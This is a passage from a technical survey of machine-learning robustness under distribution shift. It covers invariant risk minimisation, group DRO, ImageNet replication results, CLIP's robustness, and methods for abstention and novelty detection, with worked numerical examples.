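However, the 66.9% makes IRM look better than it should. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used results from the test environment to choose the settings for IRM but not those for plain training. A developer facing an unknown test distribution couldn't do that. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings for both methods at random, IRM still had clearly lower test loss, but the IRM model chosen by results in the training environments did worse than always predicting zero. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that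 the original IRM code did no better than plain training on another set of coloured digits.

### Training against the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) doesn't look for invariant features. The developer chooses a set Q of distributions that the model might meet, and training becomes a game. The developer picks a model f, an opponent picks the distribution q in Q on which f does worst, and the developer tries to make that worst risk as small as possible:

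minimise, over f, the maximum of R(f, q) over all q in Q.

The outcome depends heavily on Q, as three choices for Coloured MNIST show:

- Q contains only mixtures of the two training environments. The worst-case error is 20% for the colour rule and 25% for the shape rule, so DRO picks colour.
- Q lets colour agree with the label anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time. The worst-case error of the colour rule is now 90%, so DRO picks shape.
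- Q also lets the agreement of shape fall as low as 25%. The opponent can then make both features agree with the label exactly half the time, and no classifier does better than guessing. The safest model ignores the image and gives each label a probability of 50%.

DRO with the largest set loses the 75% accuracy that shape provides in all three environments that actually occur, while DRO with the smallest set still relies on the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues prove under technical conditions that DRO over the training environments amounts to plain training with different weights on them, so it can't learn an invariance that plain training wouldn't learn under any such weighting.

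Sets that require no knowledge of the shift are especially likely to make a model too cautious. Liu and colleagues list several, including conditional value at risk (CVaR), which lets the opponent keep only a fixed share of the data, such as the hardest fifth. A quarter of the labels in Coloured MNIST are flipped, so the opponent can keep only images with flipped labels, which gives the shape rule a worst-case error of 100%.

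### Group DRO and Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) keep Q realistic by using what developers know about spurious features. They sort the training examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and let Q contain every mixture of these groups. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the opponent's best choice is the worst group. If the images in Coloured MNIST were grouped by label and colour, the worst-group error would be 100% for the colour rule and 25% for the shape rule.

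Their training procedure runs as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply the weight of that group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to the new weight of the group.
5. Repeat from step 2.

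With four groups, a loss of 1 and η = 0.1, the chosen group's weight rises from 0.25 to about 0.27. Groups whose loss stays high therefore come to dominate training.

For the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training examples are waterbirds on land. A network trained in the standard way averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird type and background.

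With default settings, group DRO raised this to 76.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, the figure stayed at 41.1%, the same as with plain training. The networks had fitted almost every training example, so the loss was near zero in every group and the opponent could barely raise it by shifting weight between groups. Importance weights lose their effect in large networks for a similar reason.

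Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large parameter values much more heavily. With the heavier penalty, plain training did poorly on the rare groups and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Overfitting was still worst for small groups. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. This term is ten times as large for a group of 56 as for a group of 5,600.

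They then tuned each method separately and compared group DRO with a simpler method, sampling every group equally often. The comparison included MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never".

| Test accuracy (%) | Plain training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
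| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling achieves most of the gain on the two image tasks, so knowing the groups, rather than the game, provides much of the benefit on those tasks. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does worse than plain training. Group DRO has the best worst-group accuracy on all three tasks, though it loses 3.5 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds. But someone has to identify the spurious feature in advance and record it for every training example. The guarantee also covers only changes in how common the groups are, so it doesn't extend to a bird photographed on snow.

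### Too few environments

IRM is meant for cases where nobody has identified the spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the average values of the spurious features for each label change with the environment. If the observed data are a linear function of both kinds of feature, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more environments than spurious features, and otherwise its best solution uses spurious features.

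Changes in unreliable features can cancel out, so a combination of them can look invariant. Suppose two spurious features have the same random spread, and each one's average is the label (+1 or −1) times a strength. The strengths are 3 and 1 in one training environment and 1 and 3 in the other. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both environments and so looks invariant. In a test environment where both strengths are −2, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths of 2 and 4 would show that the sum is unstable, because its strength there is 6. No other combination of the two features would look invariant across all three environments. But images may have far more spurious features than a developer has training environments.

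The theorem for linear models in the original IRM paper also requires many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They had no corresponding theorem for non-linear models.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that passes the IRM test but still fails to generalise. It uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training environments, but for all other inputs it behaves like a plainly trained model. With 100 spurious features, one version of it differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than four training inputs in a million, so the difference barely affects the IRM penalty. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it does no better than a plainly trained model, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, it is wrong almost every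 time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training a network would usually produce one.

### What IRMv1 fails to check

Kamath and colleagues found a different weakness in IRMv1, which more environments may not fix. The method tests only whether scaling all of a model's predictions would improve them, and a model can pass that test without being invariant.

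A simplified version of Coloured MNIST has two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. The invariant model uses only shape and has a test loss of 0.18. Plain training gives a loss of 0.28, and IRMv1 with a very large λ gives 0.38 because it relies on colour even more than plain training does. Adding training environments makes no difference if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

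The IRMv1 model outputs about 0.96 when shape and colour both point to +1, and about 0.29 when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. Rescaling these outputs does not improve them in either training environment, so the penalty is zero. Yet when the output is 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. IRM is meant to remove such differences between environments.

All three models classify by shape and make the same decisions, so the additional loss comes entirely from misplaced confidence. But when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on actual coloured digits with these percentages, IRMv1 did about as well as plain training.

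Sampling noise in finite data can also make the strict form of the scaling test reject every useful model. In another example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues imitated such noise by changing the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, and only the model that always predicts zero passed. A moderate λ may tolerate this noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

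The full IRM condition also does not always select the best model. Kamath and colleagues describe a case with two invariant predictors. One has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, while the risk of the other varies from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second predictor has the lower risk in all the training environments, IRM chooses it, even though its worst-case risk is higher.

### Replies to the objections

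The number of environments required depends on how environments can differ. In the two-input version of Coloured MNIST, any two different environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two are enough for any problem with finitely many inputs and labels, provided the probabilities vary analytically with the environment. This means that their values over a small range of environments determine their values everywhere. Continuity alone isn't enough, because the probabilities can start to behave differently just outside the range of the training environments. The theorem therefore needs only two environments, but it relies on an assumption about unseen ones that the training data can't confirm.

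Kamath and colleagues also observe that the non-linear counterexample relies on training environments that barely overlap, so a model can in effect memorise where each one lies. They cite Ahuja, Wang and others, who argue that IRM can beat plain training only when the environments overlap substantially.

Whether IRM improves on plain training also depends on the type of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces several versions of Coloured MNIST with different types of shift. In one, colour depends on the label, as in the original. In another, it depends on the random noise that flips the labels. A third has only covariate shift. Arjovsky and colleagues expect plain training to have a good chance of success under covariate shift, provided that the training data cover the test inputs and the model is flexible enough. They see more scope for IRM where p(y|x) changes,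 for instance when a model predicts the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray.

Others accept that IRM is flawed and propose a different invariance condition. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares one such method, MRI, with IRMv1 on two versions of Coloured MNIST. On one, the test loss was 0.73 for plain training, 0.47 for the better variant of IRMv1, 0.29 for the better variant of MRI and 0.24 for an ideal reference model. On the other, the losses were 1.44, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.58, in the same order. A model that always gives both labels a probability of 50% also has a loss of 0.69, so on that version IRMv1 avoided the colour shortcut but did no better than guessing.

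Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that their non-linear counterexample also applies to several alternatives to IRM. They concede that a developer can guarantee good results if the training environments approximately cover the range of environments the model will meet, but they expect plain training to do just as well in that case.

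## The view that broad training data is the main remedy

Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that plain training does well whenever the training data cover the conditions of use, which suggests that developers could put their effort into broadening the data. In the two-worlds example, 20% of the inputs in use were novel, so the error rate in one of the worlds was at least 10%. If broader data cut the share of novel inputs to 2%, that minimum would fall to 1%, and developers would not have to work out which features are spurious.

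Supporters also argue from results, most of which come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

For almost ten years, researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on the same set of held-out ImageNet photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

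Recht and colleagues took candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, choosing uploads from a similar period. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the images in grids of 48 that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also contained original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could measure how often workers selected those. For each class they drew ten new images with selection rates similar to those of the originals, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand. This gave a test set of 10,000 images.

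Every classifier was less accurate on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking barely changed. The top classifier on the old set came third on the new one, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

Recht and colleagues think the classifiers were less accurate on the new test set more likely because its distribution differed from the old one's than because years of tuning had fitted them to the old set's particular images. If tuning had fitted them in this way, the newest classifiers should have improved on earlier ones by less on the new set than on the old. The improvement was slightly larger on the new set, where accuracy was about 1.11 times the accuracy on the old set, minus 20.2 points. Tuning could still have lowered every classifier's accuracy on the new set by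 a similar amount.

They showed how small such a difference can be by making two more test sets from the same candidate images. Workers had selected the images in the main new set 73% of the time on average, and average accuracy on that set was 11.8 points lower than on the original. With images selected 85% of the time, it was 3.2 points lower, and with images selected 93% of the time, it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets had correct labels. Changing the selection rate therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range that separated all the networks since AlexNet.

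Recht and colleagues also give a simple model that produces this pattern. Suppose each image has a difficulty t, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − m)/√(σ² + 1)).

The inverse of Φ, called the probit, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. In the model, if a new test set has harder images but the same spread of difficulty, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. A drop of 0.34 takes AlexNet from 56.5% to 43% and the best classifier from 82.9% to 73%, close to the measured scores. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

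### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked whether the same regularity holds for other shifts. They trained over 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on p0 against its accuracy on a shifted distribution, both on the probit scale.

On many shifts, the points fell on a nearly straight line. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 0.997 for a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years, where models were scored on the region of the world where they did worst. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training examples from p0 moved its point only along the line. The domain-adaptation bound in the earlier section does not imply such a regular pattern, since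 it only limits how far the two accuracies can differ.

For shifts of this kind, a developer can expect any improvement in accuracy on ordinary data to carry over to shifted data, though a gap between the two accuracies remains. Finding the line that relates them requires labels from the shifted distribution, unless agreement between models can replace those labels.

Miller and colleagues derive such a line in a simplified setting. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the inputs of each class form a round cloud in d dimensions with centre yμ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1 then has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ. Suppose the shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ with γσ. The new probit accuracy is

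(αθ·μ + βθ·Δ)/(γσ) = (α/γ) × (old probit accuracy) + βθ·Δ/(γσ).

The first term puts every classifier on the same line. The second term moves each classifier off that line, but usually only slightly, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The typical size of θ·Δ is 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000.

This derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. An adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to make the second term large. A spurious feature whose correlation with the label reverses has a similar effect, because the classifier relies on that feature.

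### Where the line breaks

On Coloured MNIST, the line can even slope downwards. A classifier that followed colour on a share s of the images and shape on the rest would have an accuracy of 75 + 10s per cent on the pooled training distribution and 75 − 65s per cent in the test environment, so each point gained in training would lower test accuracy by 6.5 points. The networks from plain training and from IRM showed the same trade-off, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy on the training distribution would have picked the one that did worse in the test environment.

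Coloured MNIST is artificial, but Miller and colleagues found a medical dataset, Camelyon17, with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on the training hospitals and accuracy at a new one. The task is to say whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation, meaning training on artificially altered copies of the images, reduced it considerably.

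The linear pattern also broke down when Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, where R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Their theory predicts this difference, but they had no general way to tell in advance which shifts would produce a linear pattern.

### Effective robustness

Where there is a line, researchers can separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, fit a curve β that gives the usual shifted accuracy for each ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this baseline:

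ρ(f) = (accuracy of f under shift) − β(ordinary accuracy of f).

Models that score 75% on the original ImageNet test set usually score about 63% on the rebuilt one. If one of these models scores 69% on the rebuilt set instead, its effective robustness is 6 points.

A useless change to a model can also raise this number. If a standard model scores 75% on the original test and 63% on the shifted one, replacing half its answers with random guesses among the 1,000 classes lowers its scores to about 37.5% and 31.5%. Subtracting 0.34 on the probit scale from the new original score gives a baseline of 25.5%, so the model's effective robustness is also 6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

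They tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method meant to increase robustness. They tested them on seven natural shifts, which used unmodified images such as new photographs and video frames, and on many synthetic shifts, such as added noise or blur. Methods that helped with synthetic shifts often did little for natural ones. Models trained to resist adversarial changes to an image gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but their relative robustness there was −8.5 points.

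More diverse training data was the only intervention that gave effective robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A network trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.23 points below the baseline. Taori and colleagues concluded that further progress would probably also need new algorithms.

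### CLIP, and what made it robust

A much larger gain came the next year from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained the model on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. CLIP learns similar internal representations for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

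CLIP models used this way narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the seven natural shifts by up to 75%. On the rebuilt test set, CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

Radford and colleagues then fitted a classifier to CLIP's internal features using the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly, and the gain in effective robustness almost disappeared. Accuracy rose on the rebuilt test set, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 2.8 points on sketches and 4.7 on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. A broadly trained model can therefore lose robustness when a developer adapts it to a narrow task.

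CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness:

- **Size of the training set.** Earlier experiments had already shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
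- **Captions in training.** Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. Both followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.
- **Text prompts in use.** Over a hundred variations in the wording raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does.
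- **The training loss.** Models trained on ImageNet alone with similar losses had little or no effective robustness.
- **The distribution of the training images.** Changing this had a large effect.

The evidence for the last cause came from models trained on about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. A CLIP model reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted test sets. Fang and colleagues trained a second model on the images alone, then trained it to classify them using labels found by searching the captions for class names, which covered 11% of the images. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, with similar effective robustness. In their view, captions help only indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a diverse training set without consistent labels.

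*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about captions. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question and points out that the experiments by Fang and colleagues used models with low accuracy. Those experiments also do not show which features of the training distribution help.

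### Generalisation or exposure

Researchers chose sketches and paintings as test sets because such images are rare in ImageNet. The web contains many of them, so they may not be novel for CLIP, which was trained on web data.

Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test images in their training data. Across 35 datasets the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a model can benefit from similar images as well as from copies. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) studied CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. Such a model correctly classified 35% of the test sketches that had no similar image in the collection, and up to 69% of those with near-exact copies.

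To test whether this similarity caused the robustness, they found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test image and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to it. They then retrained CLIP on the remaining LAION images. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so the deleted images could not explain most of CLIP's performance.

The deletion still left millions of sketches and paintings of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's reduced dataset (about 12 million images) were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set (about 5,000 images).

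They then built a training set of 57 million natural images, using a strict threshold to exclude renditions, and removed natural images from the rendition test sets. CLIP trained only on the natural images did noticeably worse on renditions, and the researchers concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. Training on one kind of image still helped somewhat with the other.

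The two results are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a banjo without having seen a very similar sketch, but it does much better if it has seen sketches of other things. This generalisation is useful, though weaker than the original scores suggested.

Supporters can reply that broad training data is meant to expose the model to the kinds of input it will receive in use. A hospital wants correct diagnoses on images from its own scanners, and it makes no difference to the patients whether the model extrapolated or had seen similar scans in training. If sketches are likely to occur in use, it makes sense to train on sketches.

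This is a good defence of collecting data, but a high score on a shifted test set then measures how well the training data cover that test set, and gives little evidence about performance on inputs they do not cover. CLIP, for example, scored 88% on ordinary MNIST digits, below a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels, and a search found almost no similar images in its training data. Radford and colleagues, who built CLIP, call it "a naive assumption" that a large and varied dataset will make all data "effectively in-distribution".

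Adding data does not always improve a model. In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed the half of a 200-million-image version of LAION that least resembled a test set, and CLIP's accuracy on that test set did not fall. They also cite a finding by Nguyen and others that a model trained on two sources tends to have an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. Data help when they cover the conditions in which the model will be used, so a developer still has to predict those conditions.

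All these measurements are of models from 2024 or earlier, and the test sets are old too. A 2026 model's high score on sketches would not show that it can handle novel images unless its developer disclosed enough about the training data to rule out earlier exposure to sketches.

### Events that no dataset contains

Some conditions of use are too rare or too new for developers to collect examples of them. Suppose there are a million kinds of rare event, each occurring once in a billion inputs, so that together they make up 0.1% of inputs. A training set of 100 million random examples would have only about a 10% chance of containing any given kind, so roughly 90% of the kinds would be missing. Reducing the missing share to 10% would take 2.3 billion examples, 23 times as many. Developers can do better than random collection by searching for rare cases or simulating them, as makers of robotaxis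 may do, but they first have to think of the cases.

More data from the past cannot help with an event that has never happened, such as the first case of a new disease. A developer can add examples afterwards and retrain the model, which is reasonable when early errors do little harm but does not prevent a catastrophic first error.

Hendrycks (2022), in *Machine Learning Safety*, argues that systems in high-stakes settings must withstand unusual events that the training data do not capture. He reports that pretraining on a larger dataset can improve calibration and the detection of novel inputs even when ordinary accuracy barely changes. But he treats detecting change and withstanding it as separate problems, and wants models to flag unusual inputs so that a human can intervene or the system can switch to a safe fallback.

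## The view that a model should detect novelty and abstain

A model that can recognise novel inputs can decline to answer them, which may do much less harm than answering wrongly. In the two-worlds example, where 20% of the inputs in use were novel, suppose an error has a loss of 1 and passing a case to a human has a loss of 0.1. Averaged over all inputs, errors on the novel ones then add a loss of at least 0.1 in one of the worlds, whereas abstaining on every novel input adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 in both.

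A model should also abstain on some familiar inputs. Even an expert may be unsure whether a blurred photograph shows a dog or a wolf. The theory of abstention began with such ambiguous inputs and is simplest for them.

### Chow's rule

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, an abstention a loss of c and a correct answer a loss of 0. If the most probable class has probability p, answering with it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Abstaining has a lower expected loss when p < 1 − c, so the system should abstain in that case.

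The decision on one input doesn't affect the penalty on any other, so following the rule on each input also minimises the total penalty. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses this argument to extend the rule to any loss function, so that the model abstains when the expected loss is at least c.

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 90%. The average loss from answering is 0.05 when the top class has a probability of 95%, and 0.2 when it has a probability of 80%, which is twice the loss from abstaining. In the flu clinic, patients with both fever and a cough had a 67% chance of having flu, so the model should pass them to a doctor. The other patients had about a 5% chance, so it should answer "no flu". The average loss under this policy is 0.064 per patient, compared with 0.12 for answering every case.

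The rule depends on correct probabilities, and distribution shift can make them wrong. When 40% of patients have flu, those without both symptoms have a 13% chance of flu, so the model should abstain on them too. A model that still uses the training probabilities will answer "no flu" for all of them and be wrong more than twice as often as it predicts. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others which found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

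Small errors in the estimated probability may do no harm, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a model with c = 0.2 should answer if the true probability is 88% and also if it is 96%, since both are above the threshold of 80%.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

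The penalty c can be hard to set. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of deciding how bad a driving error is compared with disengaging an autopilot. They prefer to let the user choose an acceptable error rate and then have the model answer as many inputs as it can within that limit.

A selective classifier consists of a classifier f and a function g, where g(x) is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, E[g(x)], and its selective risk is its average loss on those inputs:

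selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)].

At the clinic before the shift, Chow's rule gives a coverage of 76% and a selective risk of 5.3%, compared with a risk of 12% at full coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every coverage, and a developer can choose a point on it by fixing either one (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, 2024).

Geifman and El-Yaniv find a suitable threshold for a finished classifier as follows:

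1. Sort a set of fresh labelled examples by the classifier's confidence.
2. Choose a threshold and count the errors among the examples above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for bad luck in the sample.
4. Lower the threshold if the bound is within the target, raise it if not, and repeat, halving the range each time.

Under the bound in step 3, a developer needs 688 answered examples without a single error to show with 99.9% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Searching for a threshold with 5,000 labelled examples takes repeated tries, which raise the number needed to about 940.

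On CIFAR-10, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. Networks had to abstain more often on harder tasks. With a target of 5%, they answered 45% of the images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 49% of those in ImageNet. With a target of 2%, they answered only 21% and 26%.

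Geifman and El-Yaniv used the probability the model gave its top class only to rank the images, so it didn't have to be calibrated. But the guarantee assumes that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use, so the 1% figure may not hold after a shift.

### Abstaining where the candidates disagree

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a stricter policy. The developer chooses a family of classifiers, and the model answers only when all the classifiers in the family that fit the training data agree on the label. This policy never makes a mistake, under the strong assumption that the labels have no noise and the family contains the true relation between input and label.

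Suppose a machine part breaks whenever its temperature exceeds some unknown limit. In the training data, every part at 70°C or below survived and every part at 74°C or above broke. Any limit between those two temperatures fits the data, so the model abstains in that range and answers everywhere else. The true limit is one of those that fit, so a prediction that follows from all of them must be right.

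This reasoning doesn't depend on how often each temperature occurs, so it still holds under covariate shift. Only the coverage can fall, for instance if a new machine runs mostly between 70°C and 74°C. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other error-free policy has higher coverage. They also show that, for a finite family, the share of inputs this policy rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.

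Infinite families of classifiers may have no useful coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a distribution on which a linear classifier must abstain on every input to guarantee that it makes no mistakes, although they also prove that coverage is good when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians. Large neural networks form such a flexible family that a model that applied the policy strictly would almost always abstain. Practical methods instead use an approximate sign that an input is new.

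### Scoring and measuring novelty

An obvious way to score novelty is to estimate p0(x) and flag improbable inputs. But Hendrycks recalls that in 2016, models of p(x) detected anomalies at close to chance level. Most of the scores below therefore come from a classifier the developer already has.

AUROC is one of two measures that researchers usually report for a detector. It is another name for the AUC from the pneumonia study, here with novel inputs as the positive cases, and it doesn't depend on a threshold.

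For the second measure, FPR95, the researcher sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector also accepts, so a "false positive" is a novel input mistaken for a familiar one. Some researchers instead set the threshold to detect 95% of novel inputs and report the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score for detecting novelty, the maximum softmax probability. Softmax is the usual way to turn a model's raw outputs into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each output, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the maximum is 67%. A lower maximum suggests a novel input.

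When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence in real digits was usually higher, so confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. A misleading confidence score can therefore still be useful for ranking inputs. Detection was worse when the new data resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets and 0.61 for words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

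### Energy

Softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores. Scores of 12, 5 and 4 give a top probability of 99.9%, and so do scores of 8, 1 and 0. To keep this information, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the energy

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)),

where fᵢ(x) is the raw score for class i. The energies in the two cases are −12 and −8, and the higher one suggests novelty. In a real example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was almost equally confident about a familiar image (1.0) and a photograph of a house number (0.99), but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

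Across six sets of novel images, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on images of textures. How large the improvement looks therefore depends on the measure.

Even with the lower FPR95, a human would have to deal with many false alarms when novelty is rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, a detector with an FPR95 of 33% flags 67 of them along with 495 familiar inputs, so only 12% of its flags are correct.

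Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. But adding the same number to all of an input's raw scores changes its energy without changing the training loss. Ordinary training therefore doesn't force energy to follow the density, and the support for the energy score comes mainly from experiments.

Developers can also train a network to treat some inputs as unfamiliar. Hendrycks describes outlier exposure, in which a classifier is trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given anomalous examples. Liu and colleagues instead trained the network to give such examples a high energy. This reduced the average FPR95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. Their examples came from a collection of 80 million web images, from which they removed only those that appear in CIFAR, so the network may have learned from images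 much like the novel ones in the tests.

### Distance and disagreement

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input lies from the training data inside the network. They take the features h(x) from the layer just before the output and calculate the mean μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

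minimum over classes of (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ).

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. An input three units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of (3/1)² = 9, but if it is three units away along the second feature instead, the squared distance is (3/3)² = 1.

Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, setting the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The maximum softmax probability flagged 32% of house-number images as unfamiliar, and the distance score flagged 55%. The distance score's share rose to 96% when they combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each image before measuring to bring it closer to its nearest class. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that Müller and Hein later improved the distance score by first scaling every feature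 vector to length 1.

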